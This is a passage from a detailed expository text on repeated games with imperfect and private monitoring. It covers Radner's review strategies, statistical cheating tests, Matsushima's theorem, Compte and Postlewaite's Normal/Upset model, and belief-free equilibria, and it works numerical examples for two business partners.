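As the window lengthens, an honest partner becomes less likely to exceed the margin by bad luck, and a cheat can exploit that margin in a smaller share of periods. But a longer window also requires more patience. Under the condition δᵂ ≥ 0.375, δ must be at least 0.990 for a window of 100 periods and at least 0.999 for 1,000.

Radner's agent does slacken, because there is no reason to work for the rest of the review once the quota has been met or is out of reach. Radner uses a bound to avoid the laborious task of working out the agent's best plan in full. The agent could always work honestly, which yields nearly the efficient payoff because an honest agent seldom fails the review. The best plan must do at least as well, so it too must seldom fail. A plan that seldom fails must deliver close to the quota, which is close to what full effort would produce.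 The principal therefore gets nearly everything the arrangement promised, however the agent times the work.

The principal is also tempted to cheat, by ending the flat wage early when the agent is far enough ahead of the quota to coast to the end of the review. The agent deters this by threatening to put in only the effort they would choose if the two met just once, for the rest of the review and a period after it. Both players see the principal's payments, so the agent needs no statistical test to detect a missed one. Radner states that these strategies form a sequential equilibrium, and he proves that both players' payoffs come arbitrarily close to the efficient ones when both are patient enough.

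They do not reach the best payoff available at a given discount factor. Radner suggested giving the agent a share of the successes beyond the quota, so that the agent keeps working after a lucky start, and making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short, so that the agent also keeps working after an unlucky one. He did not know whether these changes would make the rule optimal.

Rubinstein (1979) and Rubinstein and Yaari (1983) had already studied similar rules for players who do not discount the future. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, had covered relationships that end after a known number of periods, using approximate equilibria, in which a player can gain at most a very small amount by deviating. The 1985 article added discounting to the infinite game and dealt with both cases by much the same method.

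Patience does not work this way in every relationship. Radner cites a partnership example by himself, Myerson and Maskin in which equilibrium payoffs stay a fixed distance below efficiency for every discount factor short of 1. The business partners who share one public result likewise lose 7.5 percent at every δ. The difference is probably that an agent who slackens after a good run gains by taking value from the principal, while two partners who both slacken only lose the benefits of cooperation.

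### How much is secrecy worth?

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, found that secret reviews are only slightly better than open ones when players are patient and the signals allow them to shift value from one to another. This holds even though hiding the score removes the slackening. They compare a game in which everyone sees the signals with one in which only a mediator sees them and tells the players what to do. The mediator is committed to a plan, so here too the question of whether the observer wants to punish doesn't arise.

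Sugaya and Wolitzky's rough calculation for a secret review uses the same pivotal probability as the second test above. The best window length is proportional to 1/(1 − δ), so it is about ten times longer at δ = 0.99 than at δ = 0.9. Over such a window the count of good signals follows a bell curve, and the cut-off can be measured in standard deviations below the mean. A lower cut-off means fewer false alarms, but it also makes each signal less likely to be pivotal. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that the cut-off's distance from the mean can grow no faster than the square root of −log(1 − δ). Leaving constants aside, that is about 2.1 standard deviations at δ = 0.99 and only 3.0 at δ = 0.9999, so even very patient players cannot be very lenient.

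The false-alarm rate at that cut-off determines how much the players lose. When each player has finitely many actions, the loss under open signals shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ as players become more patient. Keeping signals secret can reduce the loss further by at most the same slowly growing factor, the square root of −log(1 − δ). Pooling evidence makes the test more accurate, but this benefit is nearly cancelled out because pooling also requires larger punishments, which are harder to turn into transfers between players.

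Secrecy helps much more where such transfers are impossible. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 1987 model by Holmström and Milgrom in which an agent works for many periods and consumes only at the end. If the agent gets no feedback, the principal can come close to the best conceivable profit by harshly penalizing a count below a threshold. If the agent sees the count, profit stays a fixed distance below that level however long the work lasts. The partners with a single shared result are in a similar position, which is why the accountant's delay helped them so much.

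### Testing for cheating without a fixed window

Real monitors often use explicit statistical tests. Under the Athlete Biological Passport, for example, anti-doping officials track an athlete's blood values and impose sanctions when natural variation becomes too unlikely an explanation. *Test-then-Punish* (March 2026), which mentions this example and financial auditing, builds equilibria from such tests and compares a test that runs continuously with one that runs in fixed windows.

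The players in its model agree to randomise in fixed proportions, for example to defect one time in ten. Everyone sees every action but not the probabilities behind it, so a defection may be part of the agreed mix or a sign of cheating. All players apply the same test to the same public history. Once the test rejects the hypothesis that a particular player is keeping to the agreement, everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

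In the continuous version, each player has a score that starts at 1. After every action, the players multiply the score by the slightly smoothed frequency with which that player has chosen the action so far, divided by the agreed frequency. If the player keeps to the agreement, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. With N players and a threshold of N/γ for each, the probability that a false punishment ever begins is at most γ. There is no such guarantee under an ordinary review rule, under which an honest partner lasts about 61 periods on average before being punished when k = 2 and W = 5.

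With two players, an agreed defection rate of one in ten and γ = 5 percent, the threshold is 40. If a newcomer defects three times in a row, their score rises from 1 to 5, then 33, then 250, and the third defection triggers punishment. A player who has defected five times in fifty periods, exactly as agreed, has a score of about 0.11. If that player then defected every period, their score would not cross the threshold until the eleventh defection.

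A good record thus lets a player get away with some cheating, so the continuous version is only a Nash equilibrium. It deters cheating when judged from the start of the game, but a player with a favourable history may later gain by deviating. The equilibrium is also approximate, because players can make small gains from deviations too slight to detect.

The proof covers only stationary deviations, in which a player switches to different proportions and keeps to them. No single test has good power against every pattern of behaviour, so a player who varied their conduct in the right way might escape detection. For stationary deviations large enough to matter, *Test-then-Punish* gives a finite upper limit on the expected time to detection, which rises when the players insist on a smaller γ. Deterrence then requires that δ, raised to the power of that detection time, exceed a critical value.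 If false alarms are negligible, the critical value in the prisoner's dilemma is again g/(1 + g), with detection time replacing window length in the earlier condition.

The batch version divides the game into windows of equal length. After each window, the players compare the observed frequencies with the agreed ones and punish forever if the difference is too large. Evidence from one window doesn't count in later ones, so players can't build up credit. This version handles every kind of deviation, including playing the most profitable actions at the start of a window. It is also approximately subgame perfect, except after a few unlikely histories.

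Its two settings involve the same trade-offs as W and k. Longer batches and looser thresholds produce fewer false alarms but leave more room to cheat within a batch. For two players with two actions each and a tolerance of a tenth of the payoff range, the formula for balancing the two requires batches of about 1.1 million periods and a value of 1 − δ between roughly 3 and 6 billionths. These numbers come from inequalities that hold for any game, so they are sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, a window of two to seven periods is enough. The upper limit on patience has the same cause as the fall in value at δ = 0.95. With the window held fixed, very patient players care too much about future false punishments.

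*Test-then-Punish* proves that under the batch version, a wrongful punishment eventually begins with probability one, as long as the agreed behaviour is truly random and the threshold is not extremely loose. It usually begins late enough to have little effect on discounted payoffs. The paper acknowledges that this may still be unacceptable where fairness matters or players dislike risk, and recommends the continuous version in those cases, despite its weaker deterrence.

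Both versions also depend on a shared history, and the article leaves private signals to future work.

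## When will someone who alone saw a bad signal punish?

The limits on k and W in the review rule cover only the partner's incentives. They give the partner a reason to cooperate, provided that the observer excludes a partner whose count reaches the threshold. With private signals, the observer may prefer not to, because exclusion also deprives the observer of future cooperation. Nobody else has seen the count, so nobody can tell whether the observer followed the rule.

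### The unravelling argument

Suppose the two business partners, Ann and Ben, play grim trigger on private signals. Each works hard until hearing a complaint about the other, then coasts forever. Ann works hard in the first month and then hears a complaint about Ben.

The rule tells Ben to work hard in the first month. If Ann believes that he follows it, she gives zero probability to his having coasted, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so she must conclude that the complaint is a false alarm. Ann also worked hard, so Ben's signal about her was good with probability 0.9. He will probably work hard again, unaware of the complaint.

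If Ann starts the punishment, she gains 0.6 once and soon loses Ben's cooperation. Counting from the second month at δ = 0.9, coasting forever is worth 1.58 to her, while overlooking this one complaint and then returning to the rule is worth 3.55, so she overlooks it. Ben can predict that she will overlook a complaint from the first month, so he can coast that month, gain 0.6 and lose nothing. Ann can do the same. Once neither works hard in the first month, the same reasoning applies to the second, and cooperation fails there too.

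More accurate signals make Ann even less willing to punish. With ε = 0.01 and π = 0.99, starting the punishment is worth 1.60 and overlooking the complaint is worth 8.47, because Ben is almost certainly still cooperating and continued cooperation is worth more. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023) stresses that grim trigger has no counterpart under private monitoring "no matter how precise the monitoring". The argument fails only when signals are perfectly accurate, because a complaint then can't be a false alarm.

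A player may punish even when she knows that a bad signal is noise. Like Ann, the firms in Green and Porter's cartel know this, but each still joins the price war because the others have seen the same price and are about to do the same. Ann has no such reason to punish, since Ben doesn't know about her complaint.

Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, show the contrast in a two-period game. Two traders exchange fruit, and each can send good fruit, send poor fruit or refuse to trade. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way. In the last period nobody sends good fruit, but there are still two equilibria, one in which both send poor fruit and a worse one in which neither trades. The traders can use the better one as a reward and the worse one as a punishment. If both see the condition of every delivery, they can send good fruit in the first period, then trade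 poor fruit if everything arrived in good condition and refuse to trade otherwise. This is an equilibrium when good fruit rarely spoils and trading poor fruit beats not trading by more than a trader saves by sending poor fruit instead of good.

If each trader sees only the fruit they receive, the plan fails. A trader who receives spoiled fruit blames the journey and expects the other, who has probably received good fruit, to trade next period, so refusing to trade would be a mistake. Bhaskar and van Damme conclude that "cooperation requires defection" under private monitoring, because a bad signal is evidence of misbehaviour only if there was some chance that the sender would misbehave.

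### Matsushima's theorem

Matsushima (1991), *On the theory of repeated games with private information*, generalised the argument. Sekiguchi (2000), *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, describes the result as showing that when signals are independent, any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises, must in general consist of an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only permanent defection. Matsushima's abstract makes a more modest claim, giving an example in which repeating the one-shot equilibrium is the only reasonable pure-strategy equilibrium, even though each player may monitor the other almost perfectly.

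The theorem needs a third assumption. Jehiel and Samuelson require a player to act the same way after any two private histories that leave the player with the same beliefs about what the opponent has seen and done. The proof then takes a few steps and does not require comparing the payoffs from punishing and forgiving.

1. Ben's strategy is pure, so Ann knows what he does in the first period.
2. Signals are independent, so her own signal tells her nothing about the signal Ben received.
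3. Her beliefs about Ben's private history are therefore the same after a good signal as after a bad one.
4. By the third assumption, she acts the same way after both.
5. Ben's first-period action therefore cannot affect anything Ann does later, and he picks whatever is best for him in that period alone.
6. The same reasoning applies to Ann's first-period action, and then to every later period in turn.

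Each assumption can fail. Signals are not independent if one event, such as bad weather, spoils both deliveries. In Bhaskar and van Damme's setup, with 10 percent noise and independent errors, a trader who receives bad fruit thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other trader did too. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, that chance is 82 percent, and refusing to trade can be sensible again. The assumption of pure strategies also matters, because bad signals become informative if a player sometimes defects at the start.

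The third assumption excludes players who are exactly indifferent between two actions and let a private signal break the tie. *Robust Relational Contracts with Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman, 2023) gives a reason to exclude them. In earlier models, an employer who alone sees how well a worker performs is indifferent between paying a bonus and withholding it, and so is willing to base the decision on performance. The paper notes that even whether a pen and chequebook are at hand could break this indifference. If small private shocks to the employer's earnings make one choice slightly better, the decision follows the shocks instead of performance, and the worker has no reason to work.

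Cooperation can also fail when signals are not independent, as Pęski (2012) shows in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*. The theorem assumes that players have infinitely many possible signals and that the beliefs these produce vary without gaps. It also assumes that small random shocks disturb payoffs in every period and that players can sort the past into only finitely many categories. Under these assumptions, players in any equilibrium of the repeated game play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every period. The conditions on signals exclude Matsushima's independent case, so neither theorem is a special case of the other.

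### Normal and Upset

In Compte and Postlewaite (2012), *Plausible Cooperation*, players punish on private signals because they cannot adapt their behavior to every detail of what they have seen. Each player is in one of two mental states, Normal or Upset. A bad signal moves a Normal player to Upset. The player then stays Upset, whatever signals follow, until a public reset, which occurs with probability q in each period and returns both players to Normal.

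Players choose only what to do in each mood, not the mood itself or what changes it, so they have four pure strategies. The cooperative one is to cooperate when Normal and defect when Upset. To support the assumption that moods are involuntary, Compte and Postlewaite cite experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which a stranger bumped into male students at the University of Michigan and insulted them. Students from the American South showed a rise in stress hormones and behaved more aggressively, while northerners reacted much less. Compte and Postlewaite interpret this as an involuntary change of mental state, shaped by upbringing.

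In their game, the gain from defecting on a cooperator equals the cooperator's loss, so L stands for both g and l. The signal is correct with probability p, whatever the partner did. Setting L = 0.6 and p = 0.9 reproduces the running example, except that players are so patient that only long-run average payoffs matter, so δ drops out. The examples below use q = 0.3, which makes a punishment last about three periods on average.

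Suppose both players follow the cooperative strategy, and let x be the long-run share of periods in which both are Normal. They are both Normal either because a reset has just occurred or because they were both Normal before and both received good signals. This gives

x = q + (1 − q)p²x, so x = q/(1 − (1 − q)p²),

which is 0.693 in the example. The same method gives the share of periods in which only one player is Upset, about 0.047 for each of them, and the share in which both are, 0.213.

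In a period when only Ann is Upset, she gains L and Ben loses L. The reverse happens equally often, so the L terms cancel on average. Each player's average payoff is therefore 0.740, the share of periods in which the other player is Normal.

| Ann's strategy | Share of periods Ben is Normal | Ann's average payoff | At L = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when Normal, defect when Upset | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
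| Always defect | 0.323 | 0.323(1 + L) | 0.516 |
| Always cooperate | 0.811 | 0.811 − 0.189L | 0.697 |
| Defect when Normal, cooperate when Upset | 0.326 | 0.326 − 0.158L | 0.231 |

### The two bounds

A player must not gain by defecting permanently, so 0.323(1 + L) can't exceed 0.740. This limits L to at most about 1.29, which is the familiar kind of limit on the temptation to cheat.

Permanent cooperation must not be better for Ann either, so 0.811 − 0.189L can't exceed 0.740, and L must be at least about 0.38. This limit is specific to private monitoring. If Ann ignores bad signals, she avoids starting conflicts over false alarms, so Ben is Normal more often. But she loses L in every period in which Ben is Upset and she goes on cooperating. If L is small, she loses too little for punishing to be worthwhile.

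In general, with m = (1 − q)/q, the upper bound is m(2p − 1)/(1 + m(1 − p²)), and the lower bound is p/(1 + pm) times the upper bound. That factor is below 1, so for any q and any signal better than a coin toss, some values of L satisfy both conditions.

The lower bound means that cooperation can fail because players have too little to lose. With L = 0.3, overlooking bad signals earns 0.754 and following the rule earns 0.740, so players abandon the rule, even though a lower g makes grim trigger easier to sustain under perfect monitoring. If we treat g and l separately, the bound comes mostly from l. With g fixed at 0.6, the cooperative strategy needs l to be at least about 0.30. A large loss l gives players a reason to defend themselves by punishing after a bad signal, whereas under grim trigger l was absent from the equilibrium condition and seemed only to discourage a nervous cooperator.

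The fourth strategy in the table is to defect when Normal and cooperate when Upset. It could be profitable only if L were large, because a player who uses it hopes to collect 1 + L from a Normal partner. Compte and Postlewaite show that it adds no further limit as long as q is not too large, and report that values up to 0.4 are safe. With frequent resets, both players would so often be Normal that defecting then could be tempting. At q = 0.3 the payoff from this strategy falls as L rises, so it never pays. (The formula in their appendix has a slip in one transition probability. Using it as printed would give 0.31 instead of 0.23 in the table, which changes nothing.)

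The probability q determines how long punishment lasts on average, so it plays the same role as the punishment length T. Raising q to 0.5 shortens the average punishment to two periods and increases the payoff from 0.740 to 0.880, and the strategy is still an equilibrium at L = 0.6. As with public signals, punishing for longer than deterrence requires lowers the payoff.

### Why accurate signals don't remove the lower bound

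Both bounds rise as signals improve.

| Signal accuracy p, with q = 0.3 | Lower bound on L | Upper bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.65 | 2.19 |
| approaching 1 | 0.70 | 2.33 |

As p approaches 1, the lower bound approaches 1 − q and the upper bound approaches 1/q − 1. The running example's L = 0.6 therefore works only for p between about 0.76 and 0.98. Permanent defection is profitable when p is below that range, and Ann does better by overlooking bad signals when p is above it.

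The limit of 1 − q comes from comparing what Ann loses in conflicts if she follows the rule with what she loses if she always cooperates. When signals are almost perfect, conflicts are rare, and Ann's false alarms start as many of them as Ben's do. Each conflict lasts 1/q periods on average. If Ann follows the rule, she loses a total of 2/q − 1 from one conflict of each kind, compared with uninterrupted cooperation. If she always cooperates, she loses nothing from her own false alarms, but she loses 1 + L in every period of a conflict that Ben starts, or (1 + L)/q on average. She therefore loses less by following the rule when L exceeds 1 − q. The accuracy of the signals doesn't affect this comparison, because it changes how often conflicts occur but not which strategy loses less.

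Ben is sometimes Upset in this model, so a bad signal is informative, unlike in the unravelling argument. In the example with p = 0.9, Ben is also Upset 44 percent of the time when Ann moves to Upset.

### Tit-for-tat

Under tit-for-tat, the best-known forgiving rule, a bad signal makes a player Upset and a good signal makes the player Normal again, with no need for a public reset. Compte and Postlewaite show that with this mental system, for almost every p, the only equilibrium is to defect in both states.

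If both players cooperate when Normal and defect when Upset, false alarms move them away from joint cooperation as often as away from joint defection. They therefore spend equal time in joint cooperation and joint defection, and each earns 1/2 on average, however accurate the signals are. A player who always cooperates earns p − (1 − p)L, which is 0.84 in the running example, because the other player becomes Upset only after a false alarm and returns to Normal at the next good signal. When signals are very poor, always defecting earns more than 1/2. Both deviations are unprofitable only when p = 1 − 1/(2(1 + L)).

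Tit-for-tat forgives a steady cooperator so quickly that a player loses almost nothing by overlooking bad signals, and so has too little reason to punish. In systems of this type, the other player's cooperation raises an Upset player's chance of recovering, and the other player's defection raises a Normal player's chance of becoming Upset. Compte and Postlewaite prove that there is a gap between the two bounds on L only if the effect on recovery is stronger. In plain tit-for-tat the effects are equal, so the bounds coincide.

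### Leniency as a threshold

Compte and Postlewaite extend the model to several levels of annoyance. While a player cooperates, each bad signal can move them up a level and each good signal can move them down one. A player who defects stays at the same level until a public reset returns both players to the lowest. Each player cooperates up to a threshold level k and defects above it, so a higher k means more leniency.

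Both bounds still hold in this setting. A more lenient player starts fewer conflicts but keeps cooperating longer with a partner who has already begun to punish, which loses the player little if L is small. Being less lenient reduces this loss but starts more conflicts, so it is worthwhile only if L is large.

In this example, annoyance has three levels, every signal moves a cooperating player's annoyance by one level, and p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 still hold. With a threshold of one, a player defects as soon as their annoyance rises above the lowest level.

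| Leniency threshold | Values of L for which it is an equilibrium | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 to 1.29 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.43 to 0.77 | 0.978 |

With two levels, a threshold of one was an equilibrium from L = 0.38 upward. With a third level, a player can wait for a second bad signal before punishing. At L = 0.6, waiting raises the player's payoff from 0.740 to 0.748 against a partner who punishes at the first bad signal, so a threshold of one is no longer an equilibrium there. A threshold of two is an equilibrium at L = 0.6, and it gives a much higher payoff because two false alarms in quick succession are rare. A threshold of three, which needs a fourth level, is too lenient, because a player could gain by always defecting. Only if L were below about 0.42 would that gain disappear.

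These numbers fit Compte and Postlewaite's general description. Allowing more strategies shrinks the range in which any given strategy is an equilibrium, but may add new equilibria. A higher threshold raises payoffs as long as the strategy is still an equilibrium, but beyond some level cooperation becomes infeasible for most parameters. The review rule had a similar upper limit on leniency.

### Returning to cooperation without a public reset

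The public reset also gives players a way to end a conflict. Without it, false alarms would eventually make both players Upset, and they would stay that way. *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) studies the standard model, which does not restrict players to mental states. It shows that if players never return to cooperation after they start defecting, any equilibrium gives sufficiently patient players close to the minimax payoff, which is 0 here.

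Compte and Postlewaite prove that when signals are accurate, the public reset cannot be replaced with private ones, in which each player calms down independently with probability q per period. If Ann calms down alone, she cooperates, sees Ben defect and becomes Upset again. A conflict therefore lasts until both calm down in the same period, which takes 1/q² periods on average, or about 11 at q = 0.3. If Ann instead cooperates throughout, the conflict ends as soon as Ben calms down, after about 3 periods. She would then defect when Upset only if L were above 2/q, or 6.7, but deterring permanent defection still requires L below 2.3.

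The first of their two repairs is a slower tit-for-tat, in which a bad signal makes a player Upset only with probability h. In each period, an Upset player forgets the matter with probability b. A player who doesn't forget forgives with probability k after a good signal (here k is a probability, not a threshold). The two bounds are compatible exactly when h < (1 − b)k, so a player must be less likely to become Upset after a bad signal than to forgive after a good one.

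Slow reactions can make another deviation attractive, which is to defect when Normal and cooperate when Upset to win back the other player. In this system, that deviation often sets the upper limit on L. With h = b = 0.1 and k = 0.9, the values Compte and Postlewaite use for illustration, L must lie between about 0.20 and 0.38 at p = 0.9, which rules out the running example. If players take offence twice as often, at h = 0.2, the range moves to between 0.42 and 0.66. The running example then falls within the range and gives a payoff of 0.967, more than either player earned with two moods and the public reset. A player who always cooperated would get only slightly less, 0.962.

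In the second repair, one player leads. Each player has a third state between Upset and Normal, which they enter when they privately calm down. In that state, the leader cooperates and then returns to Normal, while the follower keeps defecting until they see a good signal, then returns to Normal. The leader's cooperation serves as a peace offering, and if the follower has also calmed down, both soon cooperate again.

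The leader must not make this offer too early, and only a large L deters an Upset leader from cooperating until the follower does too. Under Compte and Postlewaite's approximations for very accurate signals and infrequent calming down, L must be above 3 and below 1/(2q). With q = 0.1, L must be between 3 and 5, far above the 0.6 of the running example. This arrangement therefore suits relationships in which the loss from being exploited is very large compared with the benefits of cooperation.

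### Deviations the model leaves out

A natural objection is that Compte and Postlewaite get cooperation by forbidding the deviations that would destroy it. The simplest example is a bad signal in the first period after a reset. Ann then knows that Ben was Normal and cooperated, so the signal is noise, as in the unravelling argument. But she becomes Upset anyway, because under her strategy she can't treat this occasion differently from others.

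She would overlook that signal if she could, because doing so raises her average payoff from 0.740 to 0.753 in the two-mood example at L = 0.6. But if Ben expected this, he could defect right after every reset without provoking her, and the same argument would then apply to later periods.

Compte and Postlewaite reply that the standard model requires too much of players. If a couple take turns to cook and whoever cooks either makes an effort or shirks, there are about a billion possible histories after a month, and an unrestricted strategy must specify what to do after each. To plan optimally, players would also need to know how accurately the other side sees them, which they never observe. People who choose among a few simple strategies could instead learn from experience which one does well. Compte and Postlewaite accept that this restriction works as a partial commitment.

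Compte and Postlewaite also point out that the restriction doesn't make cooperation automatic, as tit-for-tat's failure shows. Players can still always cooperate or always defect, and these two options alone produce both bounds. The equilibrium also survives if players may choose the other action with a small probability in either state. In an earlier, 2010 version, they explain that they don't apply the usual one-shot deviation test because a player who departs from the rule in one particular period has to tell that period apart from others that feel the same, and the model assumes that players can't.

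How convincing this is depends on how players arrive at their behaviour. Ann gains less than 2 percent by overlooking complaints right after a reset. She would hardly notice that gain if she learned only from noisy experience, but she would find it quickly if she reasoned about what Ben knows. Nothing in the model explains why a player who can reason this way would still punish.

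## How far can cooperation be sustained with private signals and no talk?

Matsushima's theorem assumes that signals are independent, that players don't randomise, and that a player takes the same action whenever their beliefs are the same. Players who can reason freely will punish on a private signal only if one of these assumptions fails. Jehiel and Samuelson sort the known cooperative equilibria by the assumption each one drops. The equilibria below require no messages between players and put no limits on how they reason.

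### Uncertain first moves

Ann overlooks the first complaint about Ben because she is certain that he worked hard. If Ben instead coasts from the start with probability 0.1, a complaint is as likely to come from coasting (0.1 × 0.9) as from a false alarm (0.9 × 0.1). After a complaint, the probability that he coasted therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, used this kind of doubt to construct the first nearly efficient equilibrium for patient players with accurate private signals. It covered only some prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, extended the result to all of them. In their construction, each player secretly chooses at the start between grim trigger on private signals and permanent defection. Ann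 then needs to track only the probability that Ben is still cooperating, and she defects once it falls below a critical level.

In the running example, if Ben is still cooperating, grim trigger is worth a discounted total of 4.02 to Ann and permanent defection is worth 1.76. If he is already defecting, they are worth −0.66 and 0. Defecting is therefore better for her only if the chance that Ben is still cooperating is below the critical level of 0.23. After the complaint, that chance is 0.45, because he is still cooperating only if he worked hard (probability 0.5) and received no complaint about her (0.9). Ann overlooks the complaint because, at δ = 0.9, defecting would lose her too much future cooperation.

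More doubt at the start does not solve this. The players are willing to randomise only if both plans are equally good, so each must start by cooperating with exactly the critical probability, 0.23. Few partnerships would then start with both players cooperating. In those that did, a run of good signals would make Ann so confident that her partner was cooperating that one complaint could no longer bring her belief below 0.23.

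Bhaskar and Obara solve this by making the players act as if they were less patient. Suppose both partners see the result of a monthly lottery that has a 0.44 probability of requiring them to forget the past and start afresh. The effect of a conflict today on next month then has a weight of only about 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.50. The critical level rises to 0.88, so each partner starts by cooperating with that probability. After good signals, Ann's belief that Ben is still cooperating never exceeds 0.89, because he may have had a false alarm about her. One complaint lowers it to about 0.41, and she punishes. Once she defects, Ben will probably get a bad signal about her, which gives her even more reason to keep defecting. Each partner earns about 0.74 on average.

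Partners without a lottery can play several games in rotation, a device from Glenn Ellison's work. With six games, January and July belong to the same game, and the partners ignore January's complaints until July. Each game then has a discount factor of 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and the average payoff is about 0.64. Seven games would lower the discount factor to 0.48, where the equilibrium no longer exists. More patient players can adjust the discount factor in finer steps, so they lose less from having to use a whole number of games.

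The initial randomisation is unnecessary if the signals are positively correlated. In the running example, independence implies that both partners get a wrong signal 1 percent of the time. If both got one 2 percent of the time, with each partner's error rate unchanged, they could start by cooperating with certainty at a suitable effective discount factor. A complaint would then suggest to Ben's partner that Ben had received one too and was about to punish.

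Bhaskar and Obara also show how players can reach unequal payoffs. One player defects while the other almost always cooperates, until a public lottery ends this phase. Each player then chooses a plan based on their own last private signal, in a way that rewards the exploited player for having cooperated. With the payoffs from the running example and very accurate signals, the defecting player can get close to 1.375 while the other gets close to 0. At δ = 0.9, the phase would have about a 7 percent chance of ending each month.

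### Making the other player indifferent

In a belief-free equilibrium, players do not need to track beliefs. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016) define it in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* as a pair of strategies in which each player's plan would remain optimal even if that player learned everything the other had seen. Piccione found the first equilibria of this kind, and Ely and Välimäki found a much simpler version.

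In the simpler version, Ben is in one of two states, cooperating or punishing. If he is cooperating and sees a bad signal, he switches to punishing with probability β. If he is punishing and sees a good signal, he switches back to cooperating with probability φ. Otherwise his state stays the same. Let V be the normalised value of the relationship to Ann while Ben is cooperating, U its value while he is punishing, and D = V − U.

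If Ben is cooperating, Ann's two choices are worth

- cooperate: (1 − δ) + δ(V − εβD)
- defect: (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ(V − πβD)

These are equal when (1 − δ)g = δ(π − ε)βD. If Ben is punishing, they are worth

- cooperate: −(1 − δ)l + δ(U + (1 − ε)φD)
- defect: δ(U + (1 − π)φD)

These are equal when (1 − δ)l = δ(π − ε)φD. Solving for the two values gives

V = 1 − εg/(π − ε) and U = (1 − π)l/(π − ε).

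In the running example, V is 0.925 and U is 0.075, so D is 0.85. The first condition requires βD to be about 0.083, which makes β about 0.098. Because g and l are equal, φ is also about 0.098.

Ann is now indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whichever state Ben is in. By the one-shot deviation test, every strategy is therefore a best reply to Ben's, including the same two-state rule. Punishing does not lower her expected payoff, so she can punish after a first complaint that she knows is a false alarm, and the unravelling argument does not apply.

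The payoff of 0.925 is the most the partners could get from a symmetric rule if both saw the same signal immediately, so private signals don't lower their payoff here. According to Iwasaki and colleagues, no belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma gives a higher average payoff. The rule also doesn't require much patience. The probabilities β and φ must not exceed 1, and in the running example this requires δ to be at least 0.47, compared with 0.375 under perfect observation.

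Under this rule, a player tolerates about ten bad signals on average before starting a punishment. The player decides by a private lottery after each signal rather than by keeping count, so the first bad signal is as likely to trigger punishment as the tenth. More patient players must be more lenient. At δ = 0.99, they punish only about one bad signal in 112, and the payoff is still 0.925.

The next table compares this payoff with the best payoff the restarted trigger rule can achieve at different error rates, with δ = 0.9. In each row, the error rate is both the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing a defection.

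| Error rate | Trigger with uncertain first moves | Belief-free rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.994 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.967 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.925 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.800 |

Both payoffs approach 1 as errors disappear. In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Ely (2000) states the general result that patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals can obtain any feasible, individually rational payoffs. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski worked out which payoffs belief-free equilibria can reach in general. Outside the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria usually can't reach all the payoffs in the folk theorem.

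### Same payoff, different punishments

The two-state rule is slow to restore cooperation. If both partners are punishing, each returns to cooperation only after a misleading good signal, and even then only one time in ten, so it takes about 51 months on average before either tries. Over a very long horizon, the partners would spend as much time in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation and earn only 0.5 per month. The discounted payoff is still 0.925 because they start out cooperating and, at δ = 0.9, the distant future hardly counts.

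Other belief-free rules recover faster. Dvorak and Fehrler (2023), in the online appendix to *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, derive a family of rules in which a player's probability of cooperating depends on their own last action and last signal. Under the "semi-grim" rules in this family, a player is equally likely to cooperate after cooperating and getting a bad signal as after defecting and getting a good one. For the running example, their formulas give the following probabilities for the most cooperative semi-grim rule.

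| Own last action and signal | Two-state rule | Semi-grim rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Defected, good signal | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Defected, bad signal | 0 | 0.29 |

A player who starts by cooperating gets 0.925 under either rule, but the long-run average is 0.90 under the semi-grim rule and 0.5 under the other. The semi-grim rule starts punishments more readily but ends them much sooner. It also requires more patience, with δ at least 0.64.

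Firms that meet in several markets can pool their private signals across markets instead of over time. Iwasaki and colleagues propose a strategy in which a firm always cooperates in one group of markets and punishes only in the others. The firm is much more likely to start punishing if every signal from the first group is bad. With enough markets, each firm earns more per market than under the ordinary two-state rule. Two markets are not enough in the running example. With two, the strategy needs δ of about 0.94 or more, and it yields 0.918 per market at δ = 0.95.

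### Would an indifferent player follow the rule?

In a belief-free equilibrium, Ann does equally well whether or not she follows the rule after a complaint, so she could just as well never punish. If Ben expected that, he would coast. The equilibrium requires her to choose the probabilities that give Ben the right incentives, even though she gains nothing by choosing them.

As a result, small groups of deviants can upset such an equilibrium. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, showed that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. Suppose, for example, that a few permanent defectors enter a population that follows the two-state rule. Against rule-followers, they earn 0.925, the same as everyone else. Against a defector, another defector earns 0, while a rule-follower earns about −0.35. The defectors therefore do better on average and spread.

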